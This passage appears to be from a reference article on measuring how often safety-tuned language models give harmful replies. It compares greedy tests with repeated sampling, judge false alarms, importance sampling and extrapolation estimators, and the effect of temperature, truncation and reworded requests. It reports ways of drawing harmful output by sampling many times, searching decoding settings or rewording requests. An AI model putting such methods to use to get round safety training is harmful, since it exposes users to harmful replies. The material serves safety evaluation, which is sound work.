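All these figures depend on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p threshold of 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with the number of samples.

### Whether the gap grows with capability

Joshi and colleagues go further and claim that greedy tests become more misleading as models become more capable. For each of seven models, they report the share of harmful requests on which it fails under greedy decoding and when a user sees eight samples. Four of the seven are enough to show the pattern.

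| Model | Greedy | Eight samples | Difference | Difference as a share of the eight-sample rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 points | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 26 points | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 points | 89% |

These numbers may be simulated rather than measured. The table's caption attributes the trend to "our simulations", and the paper describes the values in a similar table as simulated. Until someone repeats the experiment, the numbers are best read as an illustration of the argument.

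Even taken at face value, these figures support a weaker claim, that a greedy test misses a larger share of the remaining risk in more capable models. That share, which Joshi and colleagues call the illusion index (last column), rises from 20% to 89%. But for the five models with the fewest greedy failures, the gap between total risk under sampling and the greedy failure rate is almost the same, at 25 to 27 percentage points. The index rises for those five because greedy failures become rarer. A model with no greedy failures and one harmful reply in its entire test would have an index of 100%. Total risk under sampling falls from 75% to 28%, so by this evidence the more capable models are safer under both standards.

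The results from Angell and colleagues don't show a growing gap either. The difference between their two columns was largest, at 83 percentage points, for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, and smallest, at 18 points, for Olmo-3-7B. The same index would be 83% for Llama-3.2-1B and between 96% and 98% for the other four models, so it would hardly distinguish those four, even though their sampled rates run from 18% to 74%.

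### When models change places

A greedy test could underestimate every model's risk and still rank the models correctly, which might be enough for someone who only has to choose between two of them.

Greedy decoding and repeated sampling usually rank models in the same order. Joshi and colleagues' table shows the same order for all seven models under greedy decoding and with eight samples. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that rankings stayed the same in almost all their tests, whatever the temperature, truncation or number of samples. In Angell and colleagues' results, the greedy test and the 10,000-sample test agree on the order of every pair except Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which tied in the greedy test. With few samples, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama was ten points worse.

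The ranking also reversed in the unlearning results. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO in a single answer and still slightly less at 64 answers, but it leaked more at 128. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues also found that safety rankings can differ when testers account for sampling (*Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, 2025).

Ordinary models can produce a crossing. Suppose model C has p = 1% on a tenth of all requests and model D has p = 0.01% on four tenths of them. Each model has p = 0 on its remaining requests.

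| Replies per request | Requests with a harmful reply, model C | Requests with a harmful reply, model D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 25.3% |

With up to almost 3,000 replies per request, C fails on more requests than D. Beyond that, D fails on more, because C has already failed on every request where it can. Yet C gives 25 times as many harmful replies as D if users send each request equally often. A test with 10,000 samples per request would therefore rank C as safer, although it does more harm in ordinary use. A larger test is not always better for ranking models, because it measures how many requests can ever produce a harmful reply, and most users would probably care more about how often they do.

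Greedy tests are also less useful for comparing models with similar results. In the greedy test, Phi-4 failed on three requests and Olmo-3-7B on one, a difference that could easily be chance. Sampling widened the gap to 27.1% against 17.9% and left the order unchanged. A greedy test can separate Llama-3.2-1B from the other four models, but it provides very little evidence for ranking models that each fail on fewer than six requests.

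### Thousands of chances to be wrong

The most serious objection to these experiments concerns the judge. If a judge wrongly marks a share f of safe replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, then the chance of at least one false alarm in n safe replies is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This is the formula for harmful replies with f in place of p, so the first table in this section also gives the chance of at least one false alarm. A judge that errs once in 10,000 safe replies would be far better than any judge validated on a few thousand examples. With 10,000 samples per request, it would still flag a reply as harmful for 63% of requests to a model that never gave a harmful reply, which is almost exactly the rate that Angell and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B.

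Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, raise this objection with the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies. After 50 samples per request, it would falsely flag 39.5% of requests. They also ran an experiment that shows how much the judge matters. They sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2-7B-Chat 100 times each, at the default temperature of 0.8 in Ollama, a program that runs models on one's own computer. With one reply per request, all three of their judging methods had found no failures.

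| Judging method | Requests with at least one success in 100 replies |
|---|---|
| No refusal phrase in the reply | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model following the StrongREJECT criteria | 50% |
| Informal reading by a person | about 42% |

The first figure means only that every request got at least one reply without any of the listed refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues looked at examples and found incoherent text that repeated words from the request. When a person read the replies, more than half of the apparent failures turned out not to be failures.

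About 42% remained, though, compared with none in the single-reply test. The two results are consistent. If all 50 requests had the same p, and 100 replies were enough to expose half of them, p would be about 0.7%, and a test with one sampled reply per request would find nothing in 71% of runs. The 42% figure is rough because the reading was informal and relied on one author's sense of what counts as success, but it closely matched the strictest automatic judge's result.

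Judges tend to fail on particular kinds of text, so false alarms may cluster on a few requests rather than accumulate across all of them. If the judge errs on 1% of the replies to one request in 100 and never on the rest, the average f is still 0.01%, but only 1% of requests get a false alarm after 10,000 samples. The 63% figure is the worst case for that average error rate.

An average over replies is also much less fragile than an at-least-one rate. If the judge catches a share s of the harmful replies, the share of replies it marks as harmful is

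s × p + f × (1 − p)

With p = 1%, s = 90% and f = 0.01%, the judge marks 0.91% of replies as harmful, however many the tester draws. Missed harmful replies cause most of the error in that figure, but they barely affect an at-least-one rate when several of the replies to a request are harmful. Reporting both measures gives some protection, since each is fairly robust to the error that distorts the other. That protection ends when p falls below f. With p = 0.001% and the same judge, about 11 of every 12 replies marked as harmful would be false alarms.

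Ruling this out takes a lot of labelling. A tester would need to see no false alarms on about 30,000 safe replies to show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate f is below 0.01%. Even a perfect record on the 1,361 labelled replies that Souly and colleagues used would only show that f is below about 0.2%. At that rate, the judge would flag practically every request in a 10,000-sample test.

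Checking only the flagged replies takes much less work. To confirm an at-least-one rate, a person only has to find one actually harmful reply to each flagged request. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean reading at least about 230 of more than three million replies. The result would be a lower limit, because the judge may have missed harmful replies to other requests, but drawing more samples could not inflate it.

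### How much of the gap is real

The figures from Angell and colleagues allow a rough check on the effect of false alarms. The same classifier judged all five models, and it flagged 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If it makes false alarms equally often on each model, they can account for no more than 17.9% of requests for any model. If false alarms are also independent of the real failures, at least 68% of requests must have produced a genuinely harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, and at least 56% from Qwen2.5-7B. The minimum is only 11% for Phi-4 and zero for Olmo-3-7B.

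The assumption of equal error rates may be wrong, because a model whose refusals discuss the topic at length gives the classifier more chances to err than a model that declines in one sentence. The cut-off also matters, because an at-least-one rate depends on the single worst reply out of 10,000, and for many requests that reply may be borderline, like the fake-ID answer. But these effects would have to differ greatly between models to account for a gap of more than 70 percentage points. The large increases for Llama and Qwen are probably mostly real, while a human reader needs to confirm the increases for Phi-4 and Olmo.

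The average toxicity scores from Scholten and colleagues don't depend on repeated chances, so this objection barely applies to them. The choice of models is a bigger limitation. In the main test by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B successfully answered 24% of unchanged harmful requests on the first try, so we can learn little from its replies about models that almost always refuse. The leak@k results are convincing evidence of differences from the control model, but not of absolute levels.

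These experiments show that some safety-tuned models refuse a request under greedy decoding but still answer it harmfully often enough that a few hundred or a few thousand samples can detect it. They don't show how common this is among the models that most people use. Angell and colleagues tested five models with openly available weights, all of which, apart from Phi-4, have between one and eight billion parameters. Because of the compute required, they left out multi-turn conversations and reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their requests on a single model and warn that their results may not carry over to deployed systems.

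The gap could be smaller in newer and larger models, and the two models with the fewest greedy failures also had the lowest sampled rates. An outside group could test this directly by running the same 313 requests on a commercial chatbot, since plain repeated sampling requires no access to a model's weights. The group would have to pay for about three million replies, and the company would have to allow the requests.

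## How to estimate a small probability of harm

To apply the distributional standard, a tester must estimate p, the total probability of harmful replies to a request. For a safety-tuned model, p may be one in a million. Sampling enough replies from the model will always give an estimate, but it can take millions of them. Several methods need far fewer replies, but each relies on an extra assumption that can be wrong.

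### What plain sampling can rule out

As shown earlier, about 3/p samples give a 95% chance of at least one harmful reply, where p is the probability that a single reply is harmful. So if a tester samples n replies and none is harmful, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. For example, 1,000 harmless replies put the limit at about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million harmless replies to a single request, or about 940 million across the 313 StrongREJECT requests.

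The Clopper–Pearson bound extends this to tests that do find harmful replies. If S of the n replies are harmful, the upper limit is the value of p at which a test would find S or fewer only 5% of the time. Scholten and colleagues calculate it from the beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

upper limit = the 95% quantile of Beta(S + 1, n − S)

| Harmful replies in 1,000 | Observed rate | 95% upper limit on p |
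|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

The bound requires only the ability to sample replies, and it assumes only that the samples are independent and come from the same settings. But it applies to one request at a time. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about 16 of 313 bounds could be wrong. To be 95% confident that all 313 hold, a tester who finds no harmful replies has to use a bound of about 8.7/n instead of 3/n.

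Estimating p takes more samples than ruling out a large value of p. With n samples, the typical relative error of the observed rate is about 1/√(n × p), so an error of 10% requires around 100 harmful replies. At p = 10⁻⁶, getting that many takes about 100 million samples.

For harm scored from 0 to 1, Scholten and colleagues bound the probability that a reply scores above x. Their upper limit is the observed share of such replies plus a margin of √(ln(1/a)/(2n)), where n is the number of samples and a is the accepted chance of error. It holds for every x at once and for any distribution of scores. With 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, the margin is 4.7 percentage points, about ten times the Clopper–Pearson limit for a test of that size with no harmful replies. The same method also bounds the average score and its standard deviation. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of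 n, reducing it to one in a million would take about 1.5 trillion samples, even at 95% confidence. For rare and severe harm, it is better to fix one cut-off and use Clopper–Pearson.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events, gets its harmful replies from a less safe variant of the same model and then corrects for the difference. Write P(y | x) for the probability of a reply under the target model, the one being tested, and Q(y | x) for its probability under the variant. Angell and colleagues sample k replies from the variant and have the judge label each one. For every harmful reply, they calculate the weight P(y | x)/Q(y | x). They then add up these weights and divide by k, the total number of replies, including the harmless ones:

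estimate of p = (1/k) × the sum of h(y) × P(y | x)/Q(y | x) over the k replies

The estimate is right on average because the variant produces each reply with probability Q, and multiplying Q by P/Q gives P.

| Reply | Probability under the target | Probability under the variant | Weight if harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.997 | 0.50 | – |
| Harmful reply A | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

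The true p is 0.003, as in the opening example. Ten samples from the variant would on average contain five refusals, four copies of A and one of B, which gives an estimate of (4 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.010)/10 = 0.003. Ten samples with three copies each of A and B would give 0.0045. Ten samples from the target would contain no harmful reply 97% of the time. In this example, one sample from the variant gives about as precise an estimate as 270 from the target.

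An ideal variant would give only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the target gives them. Every weight would then equal p, and one sample would be enough. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so Angell and colleagues compare candidate variants on a tenth of the requests, pick the one that seems closest to the ideal, and use it for all of them. The least safe candidate may not be the best choice because, although it gives more harmful replies, its distribution differs more from the target's, which makes the weights uneven and the estimate noisy.

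On the StrongREJECT requests and on tests of flattery and made-up facts, the paper's estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. The comparison on StrongREJECT leaves out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. The paper also reports much smaller estimates, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. Checking that figure by plain sampling would take hundreds of billions of replies.

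The method requires the probability of each harmful reply under both models, and making the variant used by Angell and colleagues also requires the target's weights. A developer can therefore use the method on its own model, but an outsider who can only chat with a commercial model can't. P describes what users receive only if it includes the deployed temperature and truncation. The judge also has to be very accurate on refusals, because they have large weights. In the example, a refusal has a weight of about 2, so wrongly judging one refusal in 1,000 samples as harmful would add 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.003.

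### When the variant misses the target's own harmful replies

Importance sampling requires that the variant can give every harmful reply the target can give. The softmax guarantees this if sampling is not truncated, but the variant may still almost never give some of those replies.

Suppose the target in the example also gives a third harmful reply, C, with probability 0.002, which raises p to 0.005. If the variant gives C with probability 0.00001, C has a weight of 200. In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, C never appears and the estimate is around 0.003, which is 40% too low. In most of the remaining 1%, C appears once and the estimate jumps to about 0.203. The average over all tests is still 0.005, so the method is unbiased, but almost every test underestimates the risk. The tester would not notice the problem in a typical test, because the weights that appear are small and steady.

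Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and explain why language models are prone to it. A reply's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the target gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% higher than the variant does, the reply's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A variant pushed hard towards harm may also concentrate on a few easily found harmful replies and rarely produce the rest.

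They therefore tested importance sampling on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters, using events whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to 10⁻⁹. Most of the events were harmless, such as particular tokens appearing. For token events between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, importance sampling with a variant trained for the event was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the compute for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁵, but not to detect that a true probability of 2 × 10⁻⁷ exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁷.

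An outside test of Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B gave less encouraging results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method five times with 1,024 samples on requests from three categories of harm, and compared the average estimate with the rate in 10,000 plain samples.

| Category | Rate in plain sampling | Average importance-sampling estimate | Error |
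|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% |

By the square-root rule, five plain tests of the same size would have had typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so importance sampling did worse than plain testing. This may be because only 0.4% to 2.3% of the variant's replies were harmful. That is hardly more than the target's own rate, and such a variant offers little advantage. The test still shows that the promised 10- to 20-fold saving depends on choosing the variant well.

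Importance sampling can underestimate the probability of harm if the definition of harm is widened after the samples are drawn. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small story-writing model, counting a story as toxic if its score passed a threshold. At the original threshold, the estimate was off by 3%. They then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from 0.004% to 0.029%, but the estimate reached only 0.012%, because the variant they sampled from had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

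### Concentrating on promising openings

Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no variant. It samples every token from the target but devotes more of the samples to replies that seem likely to become harmful. Suppose 100 replies are under way, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. The program keeps 50 of the refusals, chosen at random, and makes 50 copies from the two compliant openings. It then rescales the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same, which gives each refusal a weight of 0.98/50 and each compliant copy 0.02/50, or 0.0004. All 100 replies continue independently, and the program regroups them at intervals. If ten of the compliant copies and none of the refusals end up harmful, the estimated probability of harm is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

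This estimate is right on average no matter how the program groups partial replies, and the samples remain valid if the definition of harm changes. In the test with a lower threshold, most versions of the method stayed within about 2% of the true value. But poor grouping makes the method inefficient. On a story prompt with a toxicity rate of about one in 80,000, random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The best versions, which grouped partial replies by the model's internal activity at first and by the toxicity score later, were about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

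A twofold gain is modest, and the method's errors on the three Llama categories (14%, 16% and 26%) were no better overall than plain sampling should achieve at those rates. Unlike importance sampling, it can't be misled by a variant with different harmful replies. It can still miss harmful replies that begin like ordinary refusals, because few samples follow those openings. The best versions need access to the model's internal activity. A version that groups by the judge's score alone needs only the ability to continue a partial reply, which some commercial services don't offer.

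### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) describes path extrapolation, which also uses a less safe variant but doesn't weight individual replies. At each token, the program blends the variant's and the original model's scores for every possible next token. A setting t controls the blend, from 0 for the variant to 1 for the original model. The tester measures how often the blended model complies at values of t where compliance is common, then extends the trend to t = 1.

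The method works because the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as t rises, once the rate is below 50%. Suppose a blended model complies 30% of the time at t = 0.60, 3% at t = 0.75 and 0.3% at t = 0.90. The rate falls tenfold for each step of 0.15, so extending the line gives about 0.065% at t = 1. This linearity has been observed but not proved, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may fail in other settings.

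They tried the method on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 replies, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Path extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling that used up to 30 times as many replies. The score is the chance that a request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group, so it measures how well a method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates p. It would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high.

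Path extrapolation also beat importance sampling in their test. But they ran importance sampling with the less safe model and didn't search for a closer variant, a step Angell and colleagues consider essential, so the result doesn't show which method is better.

The extrapolation can extend far beyond the data. The fit used at most 100 replies at each value of t, so the lowest rate it could include was 1%, and an estimate of 10⁻⁵ extends the line over three more orders of magnitude. If the rate in the example fell twice as steeply after t = 0.90, the true value would be 0.014% instead of 0.065%. More samples at the same values of t would not correct this error, though they would eventually correct an importance-sampling estimate.

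Path extrapolation can also fail when the target produces a kind of harmful reply that the variant does not make more likely. Suppose this kind has a probability of 0.1% at every value of t, while the other kind becomes rarer along the path. The 0.1% is barely noticeable beside rates of 30% and 3%, but at t = 1 it accounts for about 60% of all harmful replies. The line mainly tracks the kind that becomes rarer, so it underestimates the total. A tester also needs both models' next-token scores at every step, though not the probabilities of complete replies. For a closed model, in practice only the developer has these scores.

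### Why an average over requests misleads

These methods estimate p for one request. As an earlier example showed, the average p over many requests can't tell a tester how many of them would eventually produce a harmful reply, which depends on how p varies between requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the variation with a beta distribution, whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. In their method, SABER, the average p is α/(α + β), and for large N the share of requests with no harmful reply after N attempts is about

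[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N⁻ᵅ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 9%. If every request had that value, fewer than one in 10,000 would get through 100 attempts without a harmful reply. The formula gives 27% after 100 attempts and 11% after 1,000. The requests that last this long are mostly those with p below about 1/N, and α determines how common they are. A smaller α means more of them and a slower decline.

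To make a forecast, Feng and colleagues sample n replies to each request, fit α and β to the counts of harmful replies, and extend the observed result:

share with no harmful reply after N = share with none after n × (n/N)ᵅ

The usual alternative treats each request's observed rate of harmful replies as its true probability of harm. A request with no harmful reply in 100 attempts then gets a probability of zero, however many more attempts are made, so the forecast of harm is too low.

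A test of SABER against the usual approach used 159 HarmBench requests, two models, two judges and three automated ways of disguising the requests. Because the requests were disguised, the absolute rates don't apply to ordinary requests. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the share of requests that would produce a harmful reply within 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the usual approach. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the 12 errors in its results table average 1.66.) In one case, SABER predicted 89.4% and the usual approach predicted 77.2%, while the true share was 92.6%.

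SABER requires only sampled replies and labels, so an outside group can use it on a commercial model. It uses no variant, so it can't inherit a variant's blind spots, but it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations. This distribution gives every request some chance of a harmful reply, so the predicted share approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a fixed share of requests never produces a harmful reply. A hundred harmless replies aren't enough to determine whether a request belongs to that share or has a p of one in 100,000, and the two versions' predictions diverge as N increases.

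The forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. They also covered only a tenfold increase in attempts, far less than the increase from a laboratory test to a large service. In the simulations, it was better to spend a fixed number of samples on many requests, with a few attempts at each. With 10,000 samples, the estimate of α was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

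### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may also want to know the highest p among a million requests after testing a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast this maximum with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. They convert each request's p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score often falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

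In effect, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log₁₀ p for the worst request by a constant factor. If one test request in 100 has p above 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻³, then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives a p of 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, for the worst request in 10,000, and applying it once more gives about 2% for the worst in 100,000.

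Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

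Most of these tests used the fixed sentence mentioned earlier as a stand-in for harm. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies per request and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. It included only substances for which each of 100 requests produced the keyword in fewer than half of its replies. The average forecast error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but still about 17 percentage points in the probability itself.

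The forecast assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption fails if users change their questions in response to refusals. The forecast also depends on only ten values, so a different test set of the same size can give a rather different line. The fixed-sentence version requires the model's token probabilities, while the sampled version requires only its replies.

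Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of p. They estimated p for 7,725 rewordings of StrongREJECT requests, used 30% of them as the test set and forecast the highest p among the other 70%. If F is the share of test requests with p at or below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. The forecasts matched the results well, but the conditions were easy because the forecast set was little more than twice as large as the test set, and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both. This version also can't forecast a p higher than any in the test set, because F is then 1 and the forecast chance is zero. Forecasting higher values requires a fitted line like the one Jones and colleagues use.

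Combining the methods also combines their errors. A forecast of the worst request relies on the highest estimates in the test set, and importance sampling occasionally produces an estimate that is far too high, like the 0.203 in the example with reply C. One such value among the ten highest could distort the line. A developer can guard against this by drawing plain samples for the few requests with the highest estimates, where harmful replies should be common enough to count. An estimate that is far too low is harder to catch, because if the variant never produces a request's harmful replies, that request gets a low estimate and never reaches the top ten.

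## Which replies users receive: sampling settings, changed wording and filters

The methods in the previous section estimate p for one wording of a request, one set of sampling settings and no filter. Conditions in actual use often differ. An operator may lower the temperature or truncate the distribution, people word the same request differently, and a separate classifier may block a reply before anyone reads it. Any of these can change the chance that a user receives a harmful reply by a factor of 100 or more, even though the model stays the same.

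### What temperature and truncation do to p

Suppose the first token decides everything. A model opens with a refusal token with probability 0.99 or a compliant token with probability 0.01, and the rest of the reply always follows from that choice. At temperature 1, p is 1%. At any other temperature T, the odds of compliance are

p/(1 − p) = (1/99)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, the odds fall to 1 to 9,801, so p is about 0.01%. At T = 1.5, p is about 4.5%. An operator who raises the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 gets more than 400 times as many harmful replies, but a greedy test shows a refusal before and after the change.

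Temperature has an even larger effect if compliance can start with any of several tokens. If ten such tokens have probability 0.001 each, p is still 1% at temperature 1, but it falls to 0.001% at 0.5 and rises to 9.1% at 1.5.

Truncation can remove the harmful replies altogether. In this example, a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes the compliant token, so p is zero. If the refusal token had a probability of only 0.90, the same threshold would keep both tokens, and p would stay at 10%.

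Truncation removes improbable tokens one step at a time, so it can fail to exclude a harmful reply that is improbable only as a whole. Suppose a reply turns harmful only if the model picks a token with probability 0.10 at each of two steps. Then p is 1%, as in the first example, but a threshold of 0.95 removes neither token.

| Setting | One step at 1% | One step at 10% | Two steps at 10% each |
|---|---|---|---|
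| Temperature 1 | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.01% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 4.5% | 19% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| Temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 19% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 2, top-p 0.95 | 9.1% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combined settings can make p jump suddenly. In the second column, the refusal token's probability stays above 0.95 until the temperature reaches about 1.56. Just above that temperature, truncation no longer removes the compliant token, and p goes from zero to 5%.

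A lower temperature is not always safer, as the A and B example showed. If 99 of 100 requests have p = 1% at temperature 1 and the other has p = 60%, the average p is 1.6%. The average falls to 0.7% at temperature 0.5 but rises to 1% under greedy decoding, because the model then always complies with the request that had p = 60%.

### What researchers have measured

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that changing a model's settings can be dangerous. That year, Huang and colleagues got harmful replies from openly available models just by searching over decoding settings (cited in Angell and colleagues).

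Hajra and colleagues varied the sampling settings one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 64 replies to each of 400 harmful requests, 100 from each of four collections. The share of requests with at least one unsafe reply rose steadily as they raised the temperature with no truncation, and as they raised the top-p threshold at temperature 1.

That measure makes the effect of temperature look very large. In the one-step example, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 64 is under 1% at temperature 0.5, 47% at 1 and 95% at 1.5. Some of the measured rise may also come from errors by the judge. Very high temperatures can make replies incoherent, as Hajra and colleagues note, and some judges mistake incoherent text for compliance.

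Ordinary truncation doesn't remove the problem. Nguyen and colleagues used a top-p threshold of 0.9 and a top-k of 40 in the experiment where a human reader found successful replies to about 42% of unchanged requests. Every token in those replies had passed both cutoffs.

### The settings that services use

Until recently, developers who built on a commercial model could usually choose the temperature, but many no longer can. Anthropic let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, set either temperature or top-p, but not both. For its current models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and warns that some values return an error. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page on the version launched in September 2026, gives more detail on what that model accepts. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a similar restriction, according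 to an error message a developer posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, lists settings for several generations side by side.

| Model | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot-v1 | 0 by default | 1 by default |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 by default | 1 by default |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 by default | 1 by default |
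| Kimi K2.6 | Users can't change it | Fixed at 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | Only 1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 or unset | 0.99 or unset |

A developer who kept the default settings when moving from Moonshot-v1 to Kimi K2 Thinking would have switched from greedy decoding to full sampling, perhaps without noticing. In the one-step example, p would be zero at Moonshot-v1's default temperature, 0.05% at Kimi K2's default of 0.6, and 1% at Kimi K2 Thinking's default of 1.

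These settings apply to developers who call the models from their own software, and the companies' chat apps may use different ones. If a model accepts only temperature 1, nobody outside the company can run a greedy test on it, but plain sampling gives the same distribution of replies that developers' customers get. Angell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, so their 10,000-sample results are closer to this kind of deployment than to one at temperature 0.6.

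Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *sonnet 5* explains that requests to Claude Sonnet 5 still succeed if they include a temperature, but the setting has no effect. A tester who asks for temperature 0 there would get sampled replies and could easily report them as greedy ones.

### If the service decodes greedily

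An operator who runs an open-weight model can still choose greedy decoding. A greedy test then examines the only reply that users can get, so a model that passes it on a request also passes the distributional standard. There are two objections to settling the dispute in favour of the simpler test on these grounds, and the second is much more serious.

Temperature 0 often isn't deterministic, as Larsen's repeated runs showed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

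Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to the rounding differences between batches described earlier and rejected the common explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size did not affect the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

If the two continuations had been a refusal and a harmful answer, the "greedy" service would have given the harmful answer with probability p = 0.8%, more than twice the rate in the opening example. That rate would also depend on how busy the server was, so testing on an idle machine might never produce the harmful answer.

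But this can happen only where two tokens are almost tied, and sampling would often expose such requests within a few attempts. The first objection is therefore a reason to apply the software fixes described earlier or repeat the greedy test a few times, but most of the case for greedy deployment still holds.

Joshi and colleagues add that even when determinism works, anyone who learns a wording that produces a harmful reply can get that reply every time. But the operator can block such a request once someone reports it, as with model B.

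### The same request in other words

The second objection is that users don't all word a request the way the tester did. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests. Grok-3 refused to reword the other four, which concerned biological threats. The rewordings still ask for harmful things, but none uses a trick to get round the model's training. Angell and colleagues then estimated p for each rewording by importance sampling. The table shows two of the requests, one about making someone feel inferior because of their gender and one about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

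| Request | Model | p as written | p for the most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| Gender | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| Gender | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Xenophobia | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| Xenophobia | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| Xenophobia | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 45% |

The rate of 1.4 in 1,000 given near the start of this reference is for the reworded gender request. The estimated rate for the original wording was ten thousand times lower.

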